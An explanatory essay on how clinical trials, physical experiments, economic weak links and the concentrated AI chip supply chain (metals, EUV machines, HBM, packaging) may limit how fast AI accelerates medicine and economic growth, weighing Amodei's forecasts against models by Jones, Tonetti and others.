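# How supply chains and construction times limit the speed of AI-driven change in medicine and the economy

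## The forecasts in dispute and the limits they face

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does a good part of the work that scientists and engineers do on computers, and several companies expect to build systems that can do nearly all of it. Developing a cure or building a power plant also takes experiments, machinery, materials and permits, and forecasters disagree widely about how much these would slow change in medicine and the wider economy. Some expect robots that build more robots to double industrial output every year, while others expect a modest rise in growth because they think building a factory takes more than intelligence.

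In medicine the argument centres on a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he predicted that AI would allow 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress to happen in 5 to 10 years. The likely results he lists include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminating most cancer, preventing Alzheimer's disease and doubling the human lifespan. He calls these guesses and expects to be wrong about the details.

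The 5 to 10 years start only once "powerful AI" exists. Amodei uses this term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment remotely. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

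### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei rejects both the view that such a country would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little because data and social obstacles already limit progress. He takes a position in between, based on an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once every plane has a pilot, more pilots are no use. Similarly, the value of extra intelligence depends on what else is in short supply, and he names five things that might be.

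The speed of the outside world matters most for medicine. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before. Another limit is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and cleverer physicists would make little more progress until someone built a bigger accelerator. Some systems are also intrinsically complex. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so if the error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends useful prediction by only about ten days. Human constraints include the law on clinical trials (tests of treatments on people), habits, and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, both of which work. Physical laws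 also set limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy a computer needs to erase one bit.

Amodei treats only the physical laws as absolute. He expects the other limits to be strict at first and to loosen as powerful AI finds ways around them, such as inventing a laboratory test to replace an animal experiment or helping to reform the trial system. He also thinks powerful AI will probably build still more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the extra intelligence would face the same shortages. A more optimistic reader could fairly object that he lists the limits without measuring most of them, and that it is hard to be confident a far cleverer system would find no way past them.

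### Latency, throughput and the critical path

A bakery can illustrate three terms from the study of production that help to show how a shortage turns into a delay. Suppose a loaf takes four hours: 20 minutes to mix the dough, two hours to rise, 10 minutes to shape, 40 minutes to bake and 50 minutes to cool. Those four hours are the latency, the time one loaf takes from start to finish, however many others are under way. The oven holds 20 loaves, so the bakery's throughput, the number it can produce in a given time, is 30 loaves an hour. The baker could prepare dough for 100 loaves an hour, so the oven is the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole process, and a second baker would not increase output. A second oven would raise throughput to 60 loaves an hour, but the first loaf of the morning would still take four hours.

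The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, which here runs from mixing to cooling. The baker can heat the oven while the dough rises, so heating is not on the critical path, and an oven that heats faster saves no time. Lead time is the wait between ordering equipment and receiving it, which is three months if the manufacturer of the second oven has a three-month queue.

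A cleverer baker might invent a dough that rises in one hour, but would still have to test it, and each test takes about four hours. The baker can compare ten different recipes in one afternoon by baking the loaves together. If each recipe builds on the result of the last, testing all ten takes about 40 hours, however many ovens the baker has.

### Why ten times and not a hundred

Amodei's forecast of a tenfold speed-up depends on major discoveries being made faster. He estimates that biology gets roughly one a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that these few discoveries drive more than half of all progress. He thinks that many more talented researchers could raise the rate at least tenfold. The same few people tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill. The discoveries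 also often come late. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. The projects behind such discoveries are often small and short of support. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work on them at once.

This evidence is suggestive at best. A researcher who succeeds once also gets a better laboratory and more money, which would make a second success more likely regardless of skill. The CRISPR example was also chosen in hindsight, and nobody has counted the bacterial curiosities that looked just as interesting in the 1980s but produced nothing useful.

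Amodei argues that a hundredfold speedup, or 100 years of progress in a single year, would require too many things to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new instruments. Experiments take time, and researchers must repeat them some minimum number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is on average at least as fast, because the longer period leaves room for steps that must follow one another. An enormous number of projects can run in parallel over a decade and each can still go through several rounds, while most could not get past the first round in a year.

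For a drug that works very well, Amodei allows about a year from end to end, and he allows for "a few tries". Three tries in sequence would take three years, which fits into a decade. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in 2026, he put the typical time for a drug candidate to pass through the American or European regulatory process at 7 to 8 years, and warned that without reform AI would "jam or overload" the system. At that speed, three tries in sequence would take 21 to 24 years, however capable the AI. There is a separate dispute about how far trials could be shortened and whether biology or bureaucracy accounts for more of their length.

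### The sceptical view

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to the 2024 essay within weeks in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). He agreed with much of it but expected slower progress, because he thought human imperfections, institutions and laws would be a greater constraint than Amodei supposed. Both accept the same list of limiting factors but disagree about the size of this one.

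The political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes a broader objection in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*. He grants for the sake of argument that machines will outthink people in some respects, but doubts that explosive growth would follow. He argues that growth is limited by the ability to build physical objects, not by a lack of brainpower, since humanity already has more brainpower than ever before. A machine may design a better mousetrap, but somebody has to make it, and product designers have always relied on trial and error. Fukuyama thinks the software industry has misled people about this. Google and Meta could grow very quickly because they had little to fabricate, whereas companies that make physical goods run into diminishing returns much sooner.

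He adds two limits, one material and one political. He argues that at 10% growth a year, China, America and Europe would soon run out of land, water and energy. His example of the political limit is clean water for a poor city. Engineers know what a good municipal system looks like, but the city lacks one because residents do not want to pay more, unionised workers fear for their jobs, businesses object to torn-up streets, and in some places armed gangs make their living by reselling water.

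Fukuyama's point about trial and error is already on Amodei's list of limits, as the speed of the outside world, and Amodei imagines powerful AI running experiments, not replacing them with pure thought. Fukuyama gives no estimate of how long trial and error takes, so it is unclear whether it rules out a tenfold speed-up or only a hundredfold one. The resource argument bears more on how long rapid growth could last than on whether it could begin. The water example is stronger, but it concerns a problem that engineers solved long ago. Nobody yet knows how to prevent Alzheimer's disease, and more intelligence is more useful for problems where knowledge is what's missing.

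Fukuyama and Amodei also disagree less about growth than they appear to. Fukuyama is arguing against forecasts of 10, 15 or 20% a year, compared with the 2 to 3% that now counts as substantial. In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei thought growth of 10 to 20% a year was possible but ruled out 300%. An economy doubles in about seven years at 10% growth and in just under four at 20%, so Amodei's range is well below the forecasts of a doubling every year.

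### The half that forecasters leave out

Both sides argue mostly in generalities, and Denain and Ho, two researchers at the research group Epoch AI, complained in July 2026 that the whole field does. In their paper *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), they divide the usual bold forecast into two claims. The first, which they find quite plausible, is that AI systems will improve very quickly once AI does all AI research. The second is that enough of these systems would then produce almost any technology within a few years. They quote the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who thinks that near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology would likely arrive a year or two into the process. Denain and Ho argue that forecasters have worked hard on the first claim and hardly at all on the second, even though some technologies, such as nuclear weapons, are plainly harder to develop than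 others, such as axes.

Denain and Ho propose forecasting one technology at a time. The forecaster first defines the technology concretely, for example as a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward. The forecaster then states what the AI can do, how many copies are running, how fast they run and what machinery they control, and uses these assumptions to estimate the time or resources the project would need. Denain and Ho prefer this to forecasting gross domestic product (GDP), because it is hard to infer from total output when a particular technology will exist. The only public example they could think of was by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size on a scale of weeks.

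Denain and Ho answer the objection that the future is too uncertain for this kind of estimate by citing Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. He argued in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket got to space. They admit to picking a success. The example also shows that the method can't easily predict dates, because Tsiolkovsky's equation established that spaceflight was possible but not when it would happen. Dates are what matter most for supply chains and construction, so an estimate of the kind they want would have to include lead times and building times as well as the physics.

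One response to the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence is to estimate a lower bound on what it could do. Suppose there were a billion AIs, each about as good as the best human experts. If they could build a given technology in a few years, smarter AIs could too. If they couldn't, smarter AIs might still succeed, but the two sides of the dispute would at least know which ability they were arguing about.

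### Three dates for one cure

A forecast that AI will "cure" a disease by some year could mean that by then someone will have discovered a treatment that works, that the first patient will have received it as ordinary care, or that most of the people who need it will have received it. The equivalent events for a new kind of robot or reactor are a prototype, a first buyer and general use. Many years can separate these events.

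Amodei told Patel that after a drug is discovered, somebody has to manufacture it, take it through the regulatory process and get it out to everyone. According to the 2024 essay, the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 won approval in nine months, and he told Patel that getting the vaccine to everyone took a year and a half. His hardest case was polio, which the Gates Foundation and others are still trying to eradicate from remote parts of Africa decades after the invention of a vaccine. Amodei expects AI's benefits to spread faster than anything the world has seen, but still with limits.

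More intelligence helps most directly with discovering a treatment. The treatment must then pass trials and regulatory review before it reaches its first patients, and supplying millions of people takes factories, money and clinics. Medicine may have an advantage at this last stage because, as Amodei notes, doctors and patients generally use new drugs once they exist, whereas supersonic aircraft never came into general use. Some results would also take longer to confirm than to achieve. If researchers doubled the human lifespan within ten years, nobody would know yet, because the people treated would not have lived long enough to show it.

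### Whether Amodei has changed the forecast

Amodei has not withdrawn or lengthened the medical forecast, but he has moved its starting point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", counting from the time of writing rather than from the arrival of powerful AI. The shift is small, because he had told Patel he expected powerful AI in 2026 or perhaps 2027, give or take a year or two.

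A larger change came in November 2026, when Anthropic was about to sell its shares to the public. In a video for investors, Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, as Rob Thubron reported in TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*. His 2024 essay had been more cautious, saying that some rare cancers might persist and that the damage in people who already had Alzheimer's might be very difficult to reverse. A disease is a relic only once most people are free of it, so the new wording commits him to the last of the three dates. Medical experts replied that long trials rule out a complete cure within ten years. Amodei's own figure for the regulatory process is 7 to 8 years, so a drug would have to enter it by about 2028 or 2029 to win approval before the ten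 years are up. The prediction therefore depends on much shorter trials, on drugs already close to testing, or on both.

Dario Amodei has been more careful on other occasions. In August 2026 he said the fairest criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not delivered (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*). After Anthropic's stock-market debut in November, he repeated that sufficiently powerful AI, working with people, could compress a century of progress into a decade. But Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* also quotes him saying that "all we have are early results" and that experiments and clinical trials will still take time.

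In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing AI development through legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. If these limits delayed powerful AI by two years, the 2024 forecast would shift two years later, but the predictions of September and November 2026 would have two fewer years in which to come true.

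## How one slow step limits the speed of the whole

Suppose a research project takes ten years. Three are spent on thinking, including reading, designing experiments and analysing results, and seven on physical work such as growing cells, building instruments and following patients. If each step has to wait for the one before it and AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the project still takes seven years, so it is 1.43 times as fast.

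The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers in 1967, pointing out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program they can share. In the general form of Amdahl's law, if the work that takes up a fraction p of the original time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s). In the example, thinking takes up three years of a ten-year project, so p is 0.3. Thinking ten times faster shortens the project to 7.3 years, and thinking a hundred times faster shortens it to 7.03, only about three months less.

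To make a ten-year project ten times faster, AI would have to remove nine of the ten years. If AI could do the thinking instantly, thinking would have to make up 90% of the original project. Amodei imagines powerful AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times, thinking would have to make up 91% of the original project, and at 10 times, all of it.

Amdahl's law is about latency, but Amodei's forecast is partly about throughput, which a field can raise by running more projects at once. The law also assumes the steps are fixed, as they are when a program runs on more processors, whereas a research project can change which experiments it does. If better planning halved the physical work as well as making the thinking instantaneous, the project would take three and a half years and the speed-up would be 2.86. But the law can also overestimate the speed-up, because researchers often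 plan the next experiment while the current one is running, and eliminating that planning time does not shorten the project.

### What a research budget can buy

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model to measure what Amodei calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". He treats research as a set of tasks that people can do, some of which machines can also do. His machines include telescopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. A research team divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the most progress.

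Progress depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and a parameter θ (theta) that sets how much low output on one task reduces overall progress. If r is the output of a task, progress is proportional to (average of r^θ)^(1/θ). At θ = 1 this is the ordinary average, so high output on one task makes up for low output on another. As θ falls, the weakest tasks count for more, and as it approaches minus infinity, only the weakest task matters.

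Jones mostly uses θ = −1, which gives the harmonic mean, the same average that Amdahl's law uses for speeds. A driver who covers half the distance at 50 kilometres an hour cannot average more than 100 for the whole trip, even if the other half takes no time.

Official figures put labour at about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones sets the machines' share at one third. He then asks what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. The answer at θ = −1 takes only a few steps:

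1. The inverse of progress is the average of 1/r over all tasks, so each task adds some drag, and a task with low output adds a lot.
2. When a team has divided its budget in the best way, the tasks that take a third of the money also cause a third of the drag.
3. Infinitely productive machines remove that third. Two-thirds of the drag remains, which multiplies progress by 1.5.
4. The team no longer needs to spend anything on the machine tasks. It moves the money to the human tasks, which now have 1.5 times their old funding and produce 1.5 times as much.
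5. The two gains multiply to 2.25.

So even infinitely good machines would make progress only a little more than twice as fast. Machines a hundred times better than today's would already make it 2.04 times as fast.

AI cannot replace a microscope or a laboratory building, so Jones also considers the case where it covers only half of the machine tasks. Five-sixths of the drag then remains, and the ceiling is (6/5)², or 1.44. That is far from revolutionary, but Jones points out that small multiples can have large effects over time. If productivity growth rose by about that much, from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's instead of about 15 times.

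The ceilings rise steeply once AI also takes over work that people do now. Jones gives the figures 2.25, 1.44, 4 and 225 in the table below, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Share of human research tasks AI takes over | Ceiling if all machine tasks become infinitely productive | Ceiling if only half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.44 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
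| 50% | 9 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 18 times |
| All | No ceiling | 36 times |

The figure of 225 assumes infinitely productive centrifuges as well as infinitely productive AI. If half of the existing equipment works no better than it does today, the maximum falls to 18, and even a laboratory with no people could not exceed 36.

For a tenfold acceleration, AI has to take over about half of the human tasks in the middle column and nearly four-fifths in the right-hand one. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. If AI took over 60% of human tasks, machines would have to become about 100 times more productive for a tenfold acceleration. If it took over 80%, a tenfold improvement would be about enough. He expects very large gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and possibly modest ones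 in drug development and particle physics.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

All these ceilings depend heavily on θ. In the simplest case, with infinitely productive machines and no change in the human tasks, the ceiling is 1.8 at θ = −2, 2.25 at θ = −1 and 3.4 at θ = −1/2, and there is no ceiling at θ = 0.

Jones bases his value on a 2019 study that he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimates suggested a negative value in every field and about −1 in the median one. But they came from comparing people, not machines. Jones argues that the same principles apply to both, and they may, but a weak colleague can hold a team back in ways that a slow centrifuge does not, for instance by making mistakes that the others have to find. Jones suggests a better test, which is to vary the inputs to particular research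 tasks in an experiment and measure how much the result changes.

His other evidence comes from past inventions. Inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet the understanding of economics has not advanced at anything like that pace. Similarly, he argues that AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, enormously improved one important task without greatly speeding up drug design as a whole.

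These examples are weaker evidence for a low θ than they look, because a task can also have little effect if it is a small part of the work. If matrix inversion were 1% of economic research, a millionfold improvement would raise progress by only 15% even at θ = 0, where there is no ceiling. Under either explanation, the examples count against the idea that very large advances on a few tasks will transform a whole field.

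Whether one slow step limits the total also depends on the formula used to combine the steps. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them, and they multiply the productivities of these four stages. A tenfold improvement in design therefore raises the total tenfold even if testing does not improve. Their equation has no ceiling of the kind that Benjamin Jones finds, but they warn that experiments and clinical trials may hold back overall productivity for a long time, which suggests that they expect a ceiling in practice.

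### What money cannot shorten

Benjamin Jones measures progress per dollar. In his model, a team with ten times the budget initially makes ten times the progress, with or without AI. The model describes throughput reasonably well but not latency.

The factor of 2.25 is a gain of 1.5 because the machine tasks no longer slow the work, multiplied by another 1.5 from moving their budget to the human tasks. If the slow task is waiting five years to see whether patients relapse, the extra money can enrol more patients or start more trials, but it can't shorten the wait.

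Spending is also a poor guide to how long a step takes. Leaving an implant in a patient for two years to see whether it fails costs little compared with the salaries of the people who designed it, so a model based on spending would give the wait a small weight even if it took up most of the critical path. The true ceiling for a single medical project, measured in years, could therefore be well below the figures in the table. Those figures may be more accurate for a whole field, where speed is measured in discoveries per year.

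Jones's multiples also describe only the initial jump. In many fields each advance makes the next one harder to find, and he cites evidence that this is true of economic growth and of Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of components on a computer chip. A burst of AI research would therefore raise the growth rate more at first than later.

### From research to the whole economy

The economist William Baumol applied a similar argument to whole economies in the 1960s. He divided the economy into industries where productivity rises quickly and those where it hardly rises. As factories become more productive, they can pay higher wages. Schools and hospitals then have to raise wages too or lose their staff, although a teacher still teaches about as many pupils as before. Education and health care therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and a growing share of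 spending goes to the industries that improve slowly. As that share grows, their slow progress increasingly limits the growth of the whole economy.

Baumol called this unbalanced growth. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates it with an economy that produces only opinion essays and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy may only double in size, because essays can't replace buildings. Amdahl's law gives the same limit when only half of the work is sped up.

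Baumol's effect adds to any bottleneck in research, a combination Benjamin Jones calls a "double bottleneck". Slow tasks limit progress within each field of research, and slow fields then limit the gain to the economy. He thinks the same is true of health. A person needs a working heart, brain, liver and lungs, so if cancer were cured, heart disease and dementia would still limit lifespan. Doubling the human lifespan, one of Amodei's predictions, would require success against many diseases, and the hardest to treat would matter most.

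In Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, one faulty component can make all the others worthless. The model is named after the rubber seals whose failure in the cold destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If a machine needs all 20 of its parts and each works 95% of the time, the machine works only 36% of the time. Perfecting 19 of the parts raises this to 95%, and only improving the last part can raise it further. For this reason, Benjamin Jones argues that an AI's average score on a test is a poor guide to its value for designing a rocket.

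Economists have since extended Kremer's idea from failures to speed. Timothy Taylor's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) compares the economy to a car whose speed depends on the parts that could not withstand 300 miles an hour, even though other parts could.

### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), is the most detailed attempt to estimate this effect for the economy. They call the slow tasks "weak links" and begin with an extreme case. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. If AI made it infinitely abundant and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by about 2% at most. They then calculate that if AI became infinitely productive at all the work people do at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP, output would rise by only 18%.

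The 18% figure depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. With an elasticity of 0.5 (equivalent to Benjamin Jones's θ of −1), the gain would be 50%. With 0.75, output would more than triple. Jones and Tonetti defend their low value with studies of how easily machinery replaces labour, many of which give figures between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because those estimates also include the gain from handing whole tasks over to machines.

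They also point out that the share of national income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent data, even though computing power became vastly more plentiful. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have bought so much of it that its share would have risen.

Jones and Tonetti's account of the past is more encouraging for automation. They estimate that machines improve at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs, so an economy grows by handing more tasks to machines. If American businesses had automated nothing further after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their later productivity growth, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated. These estimates rest on weak data, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks had become automatic and when, a step they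 call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement in American business as a whole falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, letting automation and research speed each other up. If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than with a constant growth rate, and growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

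These estimates are still changing. An earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti, from January 2026, put the gain by 2060 at 19%. Slides by Charles Jones from that May showed growth reaching 13% in the fast case. The fast case also describes an economy where growth has already sped up, since it begins at more than 4% a year, about twice the long-run American average.

Long-run growth depends heavily on whether machines can do the last few tasks. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks but can never do the other 5%. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, output rises to about 3.6 times its old level, and then growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which they put at half a percent a year. If machines can do the last 5% as well, growth explodes. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) concludes that growth will not accelerate much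 until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links, and that this delays the large gains.

### Moving people to the slow tasks

One reply to the weak-links argument is that automation frees people to work on whatever is slowing progress. This is partly a fair objection to the 18% figure, which is based on the assumption that half of the country's labour, measured by pay, is replaced by AI and then does nothing else. If these people did the remaining human tasks as well as those who already do them, the labour on those tasks would double, and the same formula would give a gain of about 48%.

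This is the best case, since an accountant cannot retrain as an electrician in a week. It also raises output once, without a lasting rise in growth. The reply does not rebut the simulations either, because in them people already move to the tasks that machines cannot do, and growth still accelerates slowly.

### Replacing the slow method

A more promising reply is that AI could find another way to do the slow task. Jones and Tonetti allow for this, much as farmers have tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In their model, though, new ideas improve machines across all tasks together, in fixed proportions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where success is most profitable. He also suggests treating AI as a new kind of worker whose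 numbers grow with investment, and he doubts that parameters estimated from the past 40 years will hold once AI does the research. These are fair criticisms, but Coey admits that proposing such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them, and his essay doesn't show how much faster growth would be.

By Amdahl's law, the steps that remain limit how much a new method can speed up a project. Suppose that four of the seven physical years in the opening example go on one slow experiment, and AI finds an instant substitute for it. If thinking is also instantaneous, the project takes three years, so it is 3.3 times as fast as the original. To make it ten times as fast, AI would also have to replace work that takes two of those three years. Similarly, drug designers can now get a protein's shape from AlphaFold, but they still have to find a compound that works and test it in cells,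 animals and people.

### Growth has accelerated before

In their 2023 review, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that growth has accelerated in the past even though every economy had bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones estimates that growth rose to 10 to 20 times its pre-1700 rate with the industrial revolution. An economist in 1700 could have listed many slow tasks, such as spinning thread and hauling coal, but would have been wrong to conclude that they ruled out faster growth.

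But that acceleration took generations, and the more recent record gives less reason for optimism. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electric light, antibiotics and the internet. Computers have become about 100 million times more powerful since the early 1970s without changing that growth rate. History gives good reason to think that bottlenecks eventually ease, but little reason to expect many to do so within a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu thought most objections to explosive growth were unlikely to be decisive, but left physical bottlenecks in production as an open question.

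### When the weak links are not people

Optimists also reply that general-purpose robots would remove nearly all the weak links at once. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that robots will match a typical human worker by about 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Charles Jones's fast case. The post attributes almost all of the difference to when such robots arrive. That seems right, because Jones and Tonetti's own equations produce explosive growth once machines can do everything. The disagreement is therefore mostly about robotics and only slightly about economics.

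Even this blogger expects limits on energy and similar resources to be weak links after 2030. Jones and Tonetti's model cannot be used to estimate how much these would matter, because its only permanent weak link is human labour. In each period a fifth of output goes into new machinery and buildings, which can be used immediately, with no delay for supply or construction.

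## Supply chains that cross borders and equipment with few makers

A business that wants new machinery has to order it from a supplier. That supplier needs parts from other suppliers, and they need machinery too. The essay *A reality check on superhuman AI*, in the science magazine Nautilus, raises this as an objection to a widely read forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

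Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI would outdo people at nearly all tasks by 2027, and that by 2030 the most advanced models would run on 100 gigawatts, the output of about 100 ordinary power plants. He also expected an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that make more robots. According to a critical essay, this robot revolution is likely to take decades, because making more of any advanced product requires making more of every component in it. More robots could mine and carry the ore, but somebody would have to make those robots first, and they need materials too.

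The logic is sound, but the essay gives no figure for how long any component takes. Its one example of delay is the physics laboratory CERN, which spent years and $20 million just on a plan for its next collider. CERN answers to more than twenty governments, so it is a poor guide to how fast a company would build a factory it expected to profit from. The supply chain for AI chips is a better test, because analysts have measured most of its stages and demand has been extreme for several years.

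### Components that have to grow together

Blackwell is a recent chip from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. According to Epoch AI, each one contains two large logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies them with data. An interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring, connects the dies to the memory. The number of complete chips a factory can make is therefore the smallest of three numbers: logic dies divided by two, memory stacks divided by eight, and interposers. A factory with 200 logic dies, 600 memory stacks and 100 interposers can finish 75 chips, and another 200 logic dies would not increase that number. This is the extreme case of Benjamin Jones's formula, where only the weakest task matters.

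Production of the machines that make the components is even harder to increase quickly. Suppose chipmakers own 300 machines of one type, which last for decades, and the only manufacturer builds 60 a year. Chip capacity can then grow by 20% in a year. To double it in a year, the manufacturer would have to build 300 machines, five times its normal output, and would need five times as many mirrors, lasers and trained assemblers. The mirror supplier might then need new polishing equipment, and the makers of that equipment might have to expand too. If chip capacity then stopped growing, most of the equipment added to build the machines would stand idle.

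### From refined metal to server

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how concentrated the suppliers are at each stage of the chain. The index is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares, so a market with one supplier scores 10,000 and a market with two equal suppliers scores 5,000. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud computing scores 1,410, but high-bandwidth memory (HBM) scores 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips 10,000.

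The table combines market shares from Akimitsu, estimates of wafers and chips from Epoch AI, and capacity figures from ASML (2026), the Dutch company that makes those printing machines.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Yearly output | How capacity grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metals | China: 99% of gallium, 79% of tungsten | 909 tonnes of gallium and 85,100 of tungsten (2025) | 4 to 5 years to build a mine; gallium needs none |
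| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) printing machines | ASML, 100% | About 65 (2026) | 30% more planned for 2027 |
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC (Taiwan), about 90% | 3.2 to 3.5 million (2025) | Years for a new plant |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US), nearly 100% | Roughly 90 million stacks (2026) | Sold out, with a shortage expected through 2027 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | About 1.2 million wafers (2026) | Has roughly doubled each year |
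| AI chips and servers | Nvidia, 86% of chips; Taiwanese assemblers such as Foxconn and Quanta | 5.9 million Nvidia chips (2026) | Follows the supply of components |

The memory figure is a rough calculation. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips need about 47 million memory stacks, at eight per chip, and Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's supply.

The supply chain starts with metals. Gallium goes into the power electronics and optical links around the silicon processor. China has a near-monopoly on gallium, which has little to do with geology, since the metal occurs in ordinary aluminium ore. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an assessment that the aluminium and zinc ore already being processed could yield five times current gallium production if refineries added recovery equipment. Where a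 new mine is needed, getting from discovery to first production takes a decade or more.

Other companies refine silicon and slice it into wafers, and ASML's machines print circuits on them with light. The most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which ordinary lenses absorb, so they need extraordinarily smooth mirrors. ASML buys these from one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT. In July 2026 ASML planned to raise its capacity from about 65 standard EUV machines a year to about 85 in 2027, and was studying a further 30% increase for 2028. By October it was looking for ways to add more, because its planned output would fall short of demand in both years. Some customers already wanted to order machines for 2029 and 2030, according to *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026).

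TSMC then makes the logic dies, memory companies stack the HBM, and TSMC joins them through CoWoS packaging. Epoch AI estimates that a logic die leaves the factory about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before shipping. These waits delay delivery even when every stage has spare capacity.

More companies compete to assemble chips into servers, but the work is still difficult. Fitting 72 chips into a rack caused manufacturing problems with Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the company's denser racks for a later generation have reportedly been delayed to 2028.

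### Memory is the stage in short supply

The most concentrated stage of a supply chain does not necessarily limit output, because its only supplier may have spare capacity while three suppliers at another stage have full order books. Akimitsu's index therefore measures how exposed the chain is to losing a supplier, and finding the current bottleneck requires a different kind of evidence.

According to Epoch AI, the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) bought more than 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. They can get more wafers by outbidding the makers of phones and personal computers. Almost no other buyers of HBM are left to outbid, so getting more of it requires new production lines.

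The bottleneck in AI chip production has already moved once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, and memory became the constraint instead. Epoch AI expects memory to remain the constraint through 2027 and advanced logic to become a more serious limit as new AI chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

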